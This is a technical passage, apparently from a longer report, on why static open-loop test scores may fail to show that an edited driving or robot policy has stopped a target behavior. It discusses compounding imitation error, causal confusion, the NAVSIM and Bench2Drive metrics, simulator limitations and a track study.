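where J is the expected total cost of a run. Ross and colleagues note that some problems really do produce this quadratic growth. In one example they cite, a model predicts a sequence and uses its previous output as an input. With an error rate of 0.1% when that input is correct, one would expect 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps. By the formula they give, the model makes about 4.7 when it has to rely on its own outputs. For a behavior that can recur, such as closing a gripper on nothing, this is the difference between a rare slip and a run full of them.

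Measuring the error rate on the policy's own states gives a better bound, uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the reference takes over immediately afterwards. Braking half a second late for a school bus adds little when the bus is far away, because a good driver can still stop in time, but it adds much more when the bus is so close that even a good driver taking over could not.

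*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) analyzes an intermediate case, in which the recordings contain every situation the policy will reach but in different proportions. If the policy visits no situation more than C times as often as the recorded driver did, the extra cost is at most TCuε or T²ε, whichever is smaller. By the same reasoning, the target behavior's rate per step when the policy is in control is at most C times its rate on the recordings. If C = 5 and the rate on the recordings is at most 0.3%, the rate in control is at most 1.5%. In the two-state example no finite C exists, because the recordings contain no off-path states. Estimating C requires running the policy, so a tester can't determine it from the recordings alone.

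### Why a forget-set score doesn't supply ε

The forget set records the unwanted behavior, so its states come from a driver or robot that was misbehaving, but the bound requires states from the safe reference. The score also improves when the policy departs from the bad action, so it doesn't measure ε, which counts departures from the good action.

A retain set comes closer because it records acceptable behavior, but error rates on it are usually far too high for the bound to help. In Ranjan and Polyzou's experiments, VLA-Forget's accuracy on the retain set fell by 0.21, so the edited policy must have differed from the recordings on at least 21% of tokens. If every difference counts as a departure, the bound Tε exceeds 100% within five steps. Most of those differences are probably harmless, such as a slightly different wrist angle, but the bound doesn't distinguish them from the ones that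 matter.

### Collecting data from the policy's own states

Ross and colleagues' remedy for training is an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The expert first performs the task, and a policy learns from the recordings. Then the policy takes control, possibly sharing it with the expert in early rounds, and the algorithm records the states reached. For each state, the expert supplies the action the policy should have taken. A new policy learns from these examples and all the earlier ones, and the cycle repeats. In the racing game, the kart no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds of about one lap each. With enough rounds, at least one of the policies has a low error rate on the states it reaches, so the uTε bound applies to it.

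The same idea can improve a static test set. A tester can run the retrained policy in simulation, save the states it reaches, and have a person or a rule mark the acceptable actions. The set will then include states such as the car stopped at an odd angle behind the bus, or the gripper hovering just beside the cup. But the set goes out of date when engineers retrain the policy again, because the new policy reaches different states. Old sets can still detect the return of known failures. A tester who has already run the policy to collect its states can also count the target behavior in those runs, which is more direct evidence of whether it has stopped than results on the test set.

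In current robotics work, the expert often intervenes only when something goes wrong. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods in which an operator takes over from the robot and engineers later retrain on the takeovers. As test data, these recordings don't show whether the policy would have gone on to produce the behavior if the operator hadn't stepped in.

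Repeatedly questioning an expert may not always be necessary. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) presents a theoretical analysis in which adding noise to the expert's actions during recording supplies the needed examples of recovery. For a test set, that would mean recording drivers who start slightly out of position and have to correct their course. These recordings cover states near the normal path, but not states that the policy reaches only after a long series of errors.

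### Whole trajectories and continuous actions

Quadratic growth is a worst case, and later theory explains when imitation avoids it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied behavior cloning, the plain form of imitation learning, which trains only on the expert's recordings. They replaced the per-step error rate with the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert anywhere in a whole run:

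> ρ = P(at least one action in the run differs)

This probability is the same whether the expert or the policy is in control, since both follow the same path until they first differ. A static test can therefore measure it by checking complete recordings and failing each one in which the policy would have acted differently at any point. If the policy matches the reference throughout 1,000 independent recorded runs, it departs from the reference in at most about 0.3% of its own runs under the same conditions, whatever their length. By comparison, 1,000 clean frames only limit this share to 78%.

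Foster and colleagues also show that behavior cloning can make ρ small without needing more recordings for longer runs, if it trains with the logarithmic loss (the same cross-entropy that forget-set scores use) and uses one network for every step. If each run is scored with a single yes/no verdict, the bound then doesn't depend on the length of the run. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap to the expert didn't grow with the length of the run. But the result assumes an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, and human drivers don't. If the expert's actions vary and the score adds up penalties from each step, quadratic growth can return. The training result also concerns policies that learn from good recordings, so it doesn't cover one that engineers have altered by gradient ascent.

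Continuous actions create a further difficulty, because a steering angle will almost never match the reference exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which the average error is inversely proportional to the number of training examples, but the policy is never exactly right. Counting every inexact match as a disagreement would give ρ = 1 for a nearly perfect policy. Rounding actions into tokens, as OpenVLA does, makes exact matches possible, but the rounding error can compound.

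A policy can also have a small average error on the recorded actions and still make large errors when it is in control. Simchowitz and colleagues construct control problems in which any smooth, deterministic policy can have an error after T steps that is at least proportional to 1.05^T times its error on the recordings, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. Errors can grow this way even though disturbances die out quickly in these systems, both when left alone and when the expert is in control. The recordings fit two possible versions of the physical system, and a policy that imitates well in one can make the other unstable.

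These are worst cases, and many robot policies fall outside the theorem's conditions. Simchowitz and colleagues found that diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, drifted less, and that action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at once, helped further. Recordings that cover a wide enough range of states also prevent the problem. But if the system is unstable, no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

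Small changes to a policy's weights can also have large effects on its behavior, which matters for edited policies. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, trained a simulated walking robot on 1,000 expert runs of 1,000 steps each. Its reward in rollouts swung widely from one training update to the next, while its loss on held-out recordings hardly changed. Averaging the weights over many updates removed most of the swings. A rollout result for one saved version of a policy may therefore be weak evidence about the version saved a few updates later, even if both have the same static score.

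### When the policy learns the wrong cue

A better static score can also go with worse behavior. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can learn to brake only when the light is on. This predicts the recorded driver's braking very well, because the light is on in nearly every frame where the driver is braking. But when the policy is in control, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so the policy never starts braking.

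The same failure can occur in the school bus example without any light. Suppose a recorded driver brakes for five seconds, which gives 50 frames at ten per second. In 49 of them, the car is already slowing down. A policy that has learned to keep braking whenever the car is slowing gets those 49 right and scores 98% on the braking frames. When the policy controls the car, it approaches the bus at a steady speed, so it never starts to brake and drives past.

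Driving experiments show the same reversal. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier study in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* that compared a policy given the car's past positions with one that wasn't. The policy with this history predicted held-out recordings better, but it had about twice as many collisions when it drove (6.5 against 3.4 on average, with a wide spread). *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) cites a newer planner whose closed-loop performance fell by nearly 10 percentage points when it received extra information about the car's own motion.

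Researchers disagree about what to call this. Spencer and colleagues argue that it is ordinary distribution shift made worse by feedback, since the policy can see all the relevant variables and would learn the right rule from enough varied data. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats one version, where the policy repeats its previous action, as a widespread form of causal confusion. Under either explanation, testers can't trust the score on held-out recordings.

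Robot-arm data contains such cues too. In successful demonstrations, a closed gripper on its way to the destination nearly always holds an object, so a closed gripper predicts well that the arm should continue there. A policy that relies on this cue will continue to the destination with an empty gripper after a failed grasp. This may partly explain the transport hallucinations that Lee and colleagues counted. Guo and colleagues list other cases in recent robot models, including VLAs that largely ignore changes to the written instruction, and conclude that the problem remains unsolved.

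De Haan and colleagues propose setting a suspect input by hand and watching how the expert responds. A tester can look for the problem with little effort by doing the same to the policy. For example, the tester can take a recorded frame of a car braking for a bus, change the speed input from 10 km/h to 40, and see whether the policy still plans to stop. The altered input must remain plausible, and the tester has to guess which cue to alter. Rollouts that start at many different speeds and distances require less guessing. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) similarly uses control over the starting state to identify misleading inputs during training.

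### Other drivers and the controller

Other road users also respond to the policy, whereas in a recording they respond to the recorded driver. If the retrained car brakes earlier for a bus than that driver did, the car behind may change lanes and block the retrained car's view of the stop arm, a scene that no recording contains. Some closed-loop simulators miss this too, because they move the tested car but replay everyone else from the log. On the nuPlan driving benchmark, Canevaro and colleagues compared replayed traffic with cars that react to those around them by simple rules. Four planners trained on recordings scored 7 to 11 points lower, on a 100-point scale, with the reacting cars. Simple rules only crudely approximate human drivers, so the size of the drop on a real street is unknown.

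Software called a controller usually turns the policy's planned path into steering, throttle and braking. A static test scores the plan, but the car may not be able to follow it. For example, a plan may end safely behind a bus but require harder braking than the controller can deliver, so the car rolls past the bus. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) smoothed the middle of each planned path without moving its endpoint or retraining the policy. For one driving model, the average distance between the plan and the human path changed by only 3 centimeters, while the closed-loop score rose from 23.1 to 39.6. Evidence that a behavior has stopped therefore applies to the policy and controller together, and new rollouts are needed if either changes.

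### When a static test is enough

A static test can suffice when a single input and output are enough to identify the behavior and the inputs that trigger it don't depend on what the policy did earlier. For example, suppose a robot arm sorts parcels on a conveyor belt and must never pick up one with a hazard label. A camera upstream photographs each parcel before the arm can touch it, and the policy outputs "pick" or "skip" from that photograph alone. What the arm does with one parcel doesn't affect how later parcels arrive. Recorded photographs therefore test the policy as well as live ones would, provided that they come from the same camera and the same mix of parcels, and that the machinery carries out the policy's output.

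A behavior that can be recognized from a single frame, such as a gripper closing on nothing, can still be absent from recorded data because the image depends on where the policy moved the arm. If the arm reaches two centimeters too far, the camera captures a view that is missing from recordings in which the arm was better aimed. Similarly, a car's view of a school bus depends on how fast the car approached and where it began to brake. Moving off too early is even harder to detect in recorded data, because it takes several seconds to identify and can happen only after the policy has stopped the car.

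A static test can still reveal a failure for these behaviors. If the policy plans to pass the bus in a recorded frame, the behavior remains in at least one situation, but only rollouts can show whether the policy ever reaches that situation on its own.

Even for the conveyor, an error too rare to show up in the test can appear once the policy makes enough decisions. If the policy skips all 1,000 recorded parcels with hazard labels, its error rate may still be as high as 0.3% per labeled parcel. At 500 such parcels a shift, the arm could pick up at least one in as many as 78% of shifts.

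## How well do open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving?

The oldest open-loop scores measure how far a planned path lies from the human driver's, and they barely predict how well a model drives. Newer scores, which check each plan for problems such as collisions, predict it better, and in one comparison they ranked models much as a closed-loop test did. But all these comparisons use averages over many scenes, and one rare behavior barely changes an average. So even a static test that ranked models perfectly wouldn't show that a particular behavior is gone.

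Most of the studies report a correlation, a number from −1 to 1. A rank correlation, written ρ, compares only how two tests order the models. It is 1 if the orders match, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other.

### Distance from the human path

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) trained 45 models in CARLA, an open driving simulator, and compared each model's steering error on recorded drives with the share of trips it completed when it steered the car itself. Among the better half of the models, the strength of the correlation was only 0.39. It rose to 0.54 when the recordings included drives in which the expert corrected injected steering errors, and to 0.77 when they included views from side-facing cameras. Both changes add views a car might have after leaving the expert's path, so the improvement fits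 the theory of state distribution shift.

Two of the models had similar average errors, yet one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A brief steering mistake can cause a crash but barely affect an error averaged over hours of driving. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated the comparison on longer and more varied routes and found even weaker correlations. Giving more weight to frames where the model was uncertain improved the correlation by over 13%.

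*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) found that planners with better open-loop scores tended to have worse closed-loop scores on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. The open-loop score compares an eight-second plan with the human's path. The closed-loop score covers factors such as collisions, progress and comfort.

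| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score (reacting traffic) |
|---|---|---|
| IDM, a simple rule for following the lane and the car ahead | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Open, a small learned planner | 86 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed, which simulates 15 variants of IDM's plan and picks the best | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 92 |
| Replay of the human drive | 100 | 80 |

The comparison may favor IDM and related planners because IDM also controls the other cars in this simulator, as *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) points out. PDM-Hybrid provides stronger evidence. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan, so Dauner and colleagues built PDM-Hybrid by taking PDM-Closed and adding a small network to adjust only the rest of the plan. The open-loop score doubled, but the driving stayed the same. An edit meant to remove a behavior could likewise change a static score by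 altering parts of the plan that the controller never uses.

A third result concerns nuScenes, a set of recorded drives that researchers used to compare many end-to-end models. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network that received no camera or laser data, only the car's recent positions, speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its plans were on average 0.29 meters from the human driver's path, compared with 0.37 meters for the best camera-based model in the comparison. Without the command, the error was still only 0.35 meters.

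The network with the lowest error received no data about the car's surroundings. Most of the recorded driving is nearly straight, so the car's current motion is a good guide to where it will be three seconds later. The network's plans did collide slightly more often (0.19% against 0.14%), but that is a difference of two or three scenes in 4,819. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that camera-based models matched such a network only if their planners also received the car's own motion.

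### How NAVSIM scores a plan

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a static test that doesn't score plans by their distance from the human path. The model receives one recorded moment and plans the next four seconds. A simple simulation then moves the car along that plan, ten steps a second, while everyone else moves as they did in the recording. The model gets no new images along the way, so it can't correct its plan. The usual test set has about 12,000 such moments, according to *BLUE* (2026).

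The score for one plan is

> NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. If either is 0, the whole score is 0. The rest of the score is a weighted average of EP for progress along the route, C for comfort, and TTC, which is 1 if the car never comes too close to a collision.

None of these terms concerns school buses. Suppose one plan passes a stopped school bus in a free lane without touching anything and gets full marks. Another stops correctly but gets only 0.2 for progress, so its total is (5 + 2 + 1)/12, or 0.67. The plan that passes the bus scores higher. A tester can still use the recordings and simulated paths, but has to write a separate rule for the target behavior.

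The second version of the score also covers driving direction, traffic lights and lane keeping. It doesn't count a violation if the human driver committed the same one in that scene, so a car isn't penalized for, say, crossing the center line to get around an obstacle. But this exemption would be a bad choice for a forget set, where the recorded driver is showing the target behavior, because the score wouldn't count that behavior as a violation.

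### Pre-rendered views near the planned endpoint

The first version of NAVSIM tests plans only from situations that a human driver reached. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, add nearby situations. Before testing any model, they reconstruct each recorded scene in 3D and render all the camera images from positions beside, ahead of and behind the point the human reached after four seconds. These positions are half a meter apart sideways, up to two meters on either side, and five meters apart along the road.

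The test then has two stages. The model plans from the recorded images, and a simulation carries out the plan and notes where the car ends up. Then the model plans again from each of the pre-rendered views, and views close to that endpoint count most:

> s = s₁ × s₂
>
> s₂ = Σ wᵢ s₂ᵢ / Σ wᵢ
>
> wᵢ = exp(−‖xᵢ − x̂‖² / 2σ²)

Here s₁ is the score of the first plan, s₂ᵢ the score from view i, xᵢ the position of that view and x̂ the endpoint. The default σ² is 0.1. If distances are in meters, a view at the endpoint has weight 1, a view half a meter away has 0.29, and one a meter away has 0.007. Since the formula divides by the sum of the weights, the nearest view can determine most of the second score even when it isn't very near the endpoint.

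Cao and colleagues compared the result with nuPlan's closed-loop score for 83 planners. R², the share of the variation in closed-loop scores explained by a straight-line fit, was 0.8, compared with 0.7 for a single plan per scene. Distance from the human path had almost no relation to the closed-loop score.

This is good evidence for testing near the planned endpoint, but it isn't evidence about the rendered images, because the 83 planners received the true positions of cars and lanes instead of using cameras. Many of the planners were also variants of the same few designs, so they amount to fewer than 83 independent data points. In a separate check of the images, a camera-based model scored 62.3 on real images, 61.0 on images rendered from the same positions, and 44.2 on images rendered from the shifted positions. The shift in position therefore lowered its score far more than the rendering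 did.

Pseudo-simulation still leaves out much of what a rollout contains. The model receives only a prepared view near the one its own plan would have produced, and the car's recent motion in that view comes from human driving data. The test also covers just eight seconds, so a car that stops for a bus, waits and then leaves too early could easily pass.

### NAVSIM against Bench2Drive

Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test in CARLA with 220 short routes and traffic that reacts to the car. For each route, the scorer takes the percentage completed and multiplies it by a penalty factor for every violation, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. The driving score is the average over all routes.

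In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for models tested in both open and closed loop, and ran no new tests. The last column below adds approximate 95% ranges from a standard formula.

| Static score | Models | ρ with driving score | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human path | 7 | −0.36 | −0.9 to 0.5 |
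| NAVSIM score | 8 | 0.90 | 0.5 to 0.98 |
| Progress only | 8 | 0.83 | 0.3 to 0.97 |
| Drivable area only | 8 | 0.71 | 0.0 to 0.9 |
| Collisions only | 8 | 0.45 | −0.4 to 0.9 |

A useful distance score would have a ρ near −1, since smaller distances are better. Recalculating ρ from the seven published pairs actually gives about −0.14, but with so few models neither figure is clearly different from zero.

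The 0.90 is encouraging and unlikely to be due to chance alone, but eight models are too few to tell a strong relationship from a moderate one. The models also differ in their cameras, network designs and training data. Most of the driving scores come from single runs, even though the same model's score can vary by about 5 points between runs.

The low figure for collisions is the most relevant to testing whether a behavior is gone, because this sub-score counts one specific kind of bad event. All eight models scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it. When nearly every plan passes, the few failures are weak evidence of which model will crash more when it drives. A tester would have the same problem with a retrained policy that passes nearly every bus scene.

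SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight models but ranked fifth in closed loop. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to caution, because Bench2Drive can penalize slow driving. Caution may be part of the reason, but the scoring protocol they used for these models reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit, which weakens that explanation.

### A simple turn

In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked at one maneuver instead of an overall score. They tested six published driving models on 269 ordinary turns at junctions, with 99 in HUGSIM, 57 in AlpaSim and 113 in Odyssey. All three simulators reconstruct real streets from recordings.

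The static comparison used 2,406 NAVSIM moments in which the human turned by at least 30° within four seconds. A plan succeeded if it turned in the same direction as the human and at least half as far, without causing a collision, leaving the road, driving in the wrong direction or running a red light. The four models with NAVSIM results succeeded in 86% to 95% of these moments. The closed-loop rule was looser, since running a red light didn't count as a failure, but the six models passed only 36% of the turns on average. The four models with NAVSIM results also averaged 36%. A replay of the human drive passed 88% to 100% of the turns, depending on the simulator.

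Some of the closed-loop failures are turns the car never reached, often because it had already left the route at an earlier junction. Those turns weren't exposures, but excluding them raises the six-model average only to about 40%, so they explain little of the gap.

Much of the explanation is that NAVSIM's turns are easy. In about half of them, the car is already turning when the recording starts, and the models just continue the turn. The turn command comes from the recorded future, so it nearly always gives the right direction. A model that wrongly plans to go straight usually stays on the road for the next four seconds, so its NAVSIM score drops only slightly.

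On NAVSIM, the images and the car's motion usually show which way the human driver went, so a model can score well without learning to follow the command. Changing the command from left to right at T-junctions moved the end of WA-JEPA's plan by less than one degree. When WA-JEPA drove by itself, it often missed turns where the road also continued ahead.

The team also measured the effect of state distribution shift directly. They placed a model called garage at the human driver's recorded positions inside AlpaSim's junctions and checked its plan two seconds ahead. The plan went outside a one-meter corridor around the human path in 2% to 3% of frames. When garage drove and the frames came from its own positions, the plan went outside the corridor in 12% of frames.

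### Near-identical starts, different outcomes

On HUGSIM, each model drove every turn from eight slightly different starts. Most starts were 25 meters before the junction, with small changes in position, direction or speed. Five of the six models passed from some starts and failed from others on 23% to 41% of turns. AutoVLA did so on 69%.

The car's direction on the approach to the junction did little to predict failure. Ten meters before the junction, four in five starts were within 2° of the direction of the successful ones, and two in five of these still failed. The difference appeared inside the junction. Five meters past the entry, the failing car was further from the human's direction in 82% of the pairs compared.

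Two interventions tested whether such small errors in direction cause the failures. In the first, the team selected turns that each model normally passes and rotated the car by 4° at the junction entry. Rotating it toward the inside of the turn made Garage fail 3 of 17 turns and the team's own model fail 5 of 27. WA-JEPA failed 14 of 44 when the car was rotated toward the outside. Rotating the car in the opposite direction caused no failures for any of the three models, and moving it sideways by 5 centimeters caused one failure in 176 runs.

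The second intervention tried to rescue failed turns. The team rotated each plan by the car's current error in direction, typically one or two degrees, before passing it to the controller. This rescued 7 of 10 failed turns for garage, 9 of 19 for their own model, and 20 of 42 on Odyssey across three models. Rotating by the same angle in a random direction rescued 0, 2 and 1. So in about half of these failures, the plan lacked a small correction in the right direction. A real car couldn't use this fix because it requires knowing the human's path. The experiments also don't show why the models fail to make the correction themselves.

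Running each scene only once can mislead a tester. An exact repeat of an episode in these simulators always gives the same result, so a hundred such reruns of a successful turn add no evidence. Changing the starting conditions slightly can be more informative.

The team's training experiments suggest that a fix can do well on the kind of situation used to make it without improving normal driving. They pushed their model off course at junctions and trained it to recover. Afterwards it coped with 23 of 27 such pushes, against 14 for a control trained equally long without the new data. But in normal driving it passed no more turns than the control, and on HUGSIM it passed 17 percentage points fewer. By contrast, training with DAgger on states the model had reached by itself improved its turning in all three simulators.

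### One model, three simulators

Closed-loop tests also give conflicting results. The table shows the share of turns each model passed in the three simulators and, if it has one, its score on the second version of NAVSIM.

| Model | NAVSIM score | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | – | 4% | 9% | 57% |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
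| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | – | 66% | 28% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Human replay | 94.5 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

The six models rank in almost opposite order on HUGSIM and AlpaSim (ρ ≈ −0.8). WA-JEPA, for example, is the best on HUGSIM and the second worst on AlpaSim. The size of the correlation is uncertain because it is based on six models and HUGSIM's turns come from only 22 places. But a gap of 68% against 9% for the same model is too large to dismiss as noise.

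Part of the cause is familiarity, since every model whose developers had trained it on or reported results for one of the simulators did best in that simulator. The simulators also differ in how they describe the route, where they place the cameras and which controller follows the plan. The controller alone can matter a lot. When the team swapped in a controller like AlpaSim's on 12 Odyssey turns that their own model had driven without a fault, the model completed only 6 of them cleanly.

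The 0.90 looks less general when compared with results from a related paper by an overlapping team. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives overall scores for six models on NAVSIM and all three closed-loop tests. In those scores, the rank correlation with NAVSIM's second version is about 0.5 for HUGSIM, 0.1 for Odyssey and −0.6 for AlpaSim. All three estimates are very rough, and two of the six models had trained in AlpaSim, which helps explain the negative figure. Still, how well NAVSIM predicts closed-loop driving seems to depend on which closed-loop test is used. How well any of these tests predicts behavior on a real street is a separate question.

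### Why a high correlation can't certify absence

Even if a static score perfectly predicted a policy's average closed-loop driving score, a tester couldn't tell from that average alone whether the policy still runs red lights.

Take a closed-loop test with 200 routes, scored like Bench2Drive. The policy completes all of them without a fault, except that it runs one red light, which multiplies that route's score by 0.7. The average falls by

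> (100 − 70) / 200 = 0.15 points

from 100 to 99.85. The same model's score can vary by about 5 points between runs, more than thirty times as much. The policy would have to run a light on 33 of the 200 routes to lower the average by 5 points. And 99.85 doesn't identify the fault, because a policy that stopped slightly short of the finish on every route could get the same score.

The average also doesn't account for how often the policy faces a situation where it could fail. If only three of the 200 routes have a light that turns red as the car approaches, and the policy runs one of them, its failure rate is one in three, but this lowers the average by only 0.15 points. If the scoring rules contain no penalty for the target behavior, the failure doesn't lower the average at all.

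Rank correlations leave out even more, because they use only the order of the scores. If all eight models in the Bench2Drive comparison drove past stopped school buses, and the test added a penalty for this that lowered every score by the same amount, ρ would still be 0.90. A correlation across models can help someone choose which model to develop further, but certifying that one model has stopped a behavior requires counting how often that model does it.

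An overall score can hide large differences in how well models turn, even though turns are common. Garage and WA-JEPA both get 0.46 on HUGSIM's overall score, but garage passes 51% of the turns and WA-JEPA passes 68%. Most of HUGSIM's scenarios insert extra vehicles, some of which try to hit the car, so the score depends largely on how the car reacts to traffic. Failed turns accounted for only 8% to 12% of the lost points in the models that the LaWanle team checked. Similarly, when the team replaced garage with a version that receives no route, the NAVSIM score fell by less than half a point, but the share of turns passed in closed loop fell by 7 to 29 percentage points. The team recommends reporting success on each maneuver alongside the overall score. Results for a removed behavior should also be reported separately.

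### What static tests are good for

Static tests are still useful because their images come from real cameras and show a stop arm as it looks on the street, including glare and dirt. A simulator has to draw the stop arm, and a policy may miss a drawn one that it would have noticed on the street, or notice a drawn one that it would have missed there.

Static tests also take less computation than closed-loop tests. NAVSIM's first version needs one plan per scene, and pseudo-simulation needs about 13, against 80 for an eight-second closed-loop run in nuPlan. The plans don't depend on one another, so a computer can work on thousands at once. For *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) timed closed-loop tests at reconstructed intersections in CARLA and found that UniAD took 103 seconds per scene. At that speed, 200 scenes take almost six hours, so an engineer who saves a new version of a policy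 every hour can run a static test on each one but not a closed-loop test of that size.

Static tests are also easier to repeat. With the same recordings, weights and software, a deterministic policy gets the same result every time, so any change in the result comes from a change in the policy. Closed-loop runs are harder to repeat exactly. The LaWanle team found that in HUGSIM, a time limit on one calculation made a run's outcome depend on how busy the computer was. Static tests still need some care, since Cao and colleagues warn that even a newer version of a common numerical library can alter NAVSIM scores.

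Static tests are more informative when the scenes are difficult. When Yu and colleagues trained the camera-free network from the nuScenes study on their busy intersections, its plans were on average 8.36 meters from the human's path, and it completed 1% of the closed-loop scenarios. Its static score was enough to show that it drove badly. Static scores were less reliable for comparing the better models. VAD had the smallest average error, at 0.89 meters, but completed 35% of the scenarios, while UniAD, at 1.08 meters, completed 47%.

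Static scores may also compare two versions of one model better than they compare different models. Wang, Jiang and colleagues cite research at Waymo in which, within one family of networks, closed-loop failures fell predictably with open-loop error as the models got more data and computing power. The relationship did not hold between families. An old policy and its edited version belong to the same family, but an edit that targets one behavior is very different from adding data. The robot unlearning experiments, where forget loss rose sharply while the behavior stayed, suggest that the relationship doesn't hold for such edits.

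A static test is probably most useful for finding failures, because even one counts against a claim that the behavior is gone. The tester should first check that the failure is real. Zhai and colleagues found that a common collision check, which divides the road into half-meter squares, reported a collision in about 2% of collision-free human drives. Running the scoring rule on the human's own path exposes such errors, as long as the human behaved correctly in that scene.

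A tester can also use a genuine failure as the starting point for a rollout. If a simulator can reconstruct the scene, the tester can start the car a few seconds before the frame where the policy failed, vary its speed and direction slightly, and let the policy drive. Because the outcome of a turn depended so much on a few degrees, a handful of these rollouts could reveal more than another thousand recorded frames of ordinary traffic.

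## How far can a clean simulation result be trusted in the real world?

The value of a clean simulation result depends on the simulator's sensitivity, which is how often it reproduces the target behavior in scenes where the behavior really occurs. If sensitivity is 60%, the behavior's real rate can be up to 1.7 times its simulated rate. Most published comparisons of simulation and reality instead measure whether both rank a group of policies in the same order. A simulator can rank policies correctly and still miss most occurrences of one behavior.

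### What each kind of simulator can hide

Game-engine simulators such as CARLA use 3D models, computer graphics and programmed physics. *Point as Skeleton* (Wong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) notes that CARLA's images can still differ from real camera images. If such a simulator doesn't reproduce the glare of low sun, a policy that passes school buses only when that glare washes out the stop arm may never pass one in simulation.

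A log-replay simulator can remove the situation being tested, because all other road users keep to their recorded timing. Suppose the recorded driver reached a school bus eight seconds before its stop arm folded away. If the retrained policy drives more slowly and arrives ten seconds later than that driver, the arm has already folded and the policy has nothing to violate. A tester who counts every run, rather than only those in which the policy meets an extended stop arm, will record this one as clean.

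Other simulators reconstruct a 3D scene from the images and laser scans of a real drive. Wong and colleagues say these are most reliable near the recorded path. Further away, the simulator has to render surfaces that the car's sensors never recorded, and the recording often covers only part of each vehicle. Bad images can distort the result in either direction. If a bus's stop arm disappears, the policy may pass the bus when it would have stopped on the street, which is a false alarm. If a smear appears in the lane, the policy may brake for it, making the run look clean.

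The newest kind of simulator is a learned video model, which researchers often call a world model. It has learned from recordings how scenes change, and it generates the next images from the previous ones and the policy's actions. Nothing guarantees that solid objects stay solid in these images. A gripper can pass through a cup without moving it. A cup can also rise with a gripper that never touched it, which would hide a failed grasp.

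Wong and colleagues found that traffic video models that generate one frame at a time can leave slow or partly hidden vehicles standing still. A self-driving car stopped for a school bus might pull away too early only when the traffic beside it starts to move. A video in which that traffic never moves won't trigger the fault.

### Seven simulated cases on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car turning right while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates and walks on. The car ran Apollo, an open-source driving system, in a digital copy of a California test track. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. They counted a run as unsafe if the centers of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 meters of each other, which happened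 in 2% of 1,294 simulations.

They then ran seven of the cases on the real track with a pedestrian dummy. In simulation, two had been unsafe, three had been marginal (safe but close to unsafe cases), and two had been safe with only safe cases around them.

| Case | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distances on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.2 m | 2.1 to 6.2 m | 2 of 4 |
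| Unsafe 2 | 1.9 m | 1.6 to 3.2 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.1 m | 7.2 to 7.9 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.8 m | 3.4 to 14.4 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.9 m | 1.9 to 6.4 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.5 m | 2.8 to 8.5 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 6.0 m | 6.4 to 9.0 m | 0 of 2 |

The simulator was useful for finding dangerous cases. Cases that were unsafe in simulation were unsafe in 5 of 8 track runs, including one in which the car hit the dummy, while cases that were safe in simulation were safe in 14 of 15. But the simulated distance poorly predicted the distance in any single track run. In the third marginal case, the simulated car stayed almost six meters away and the real one came within two.

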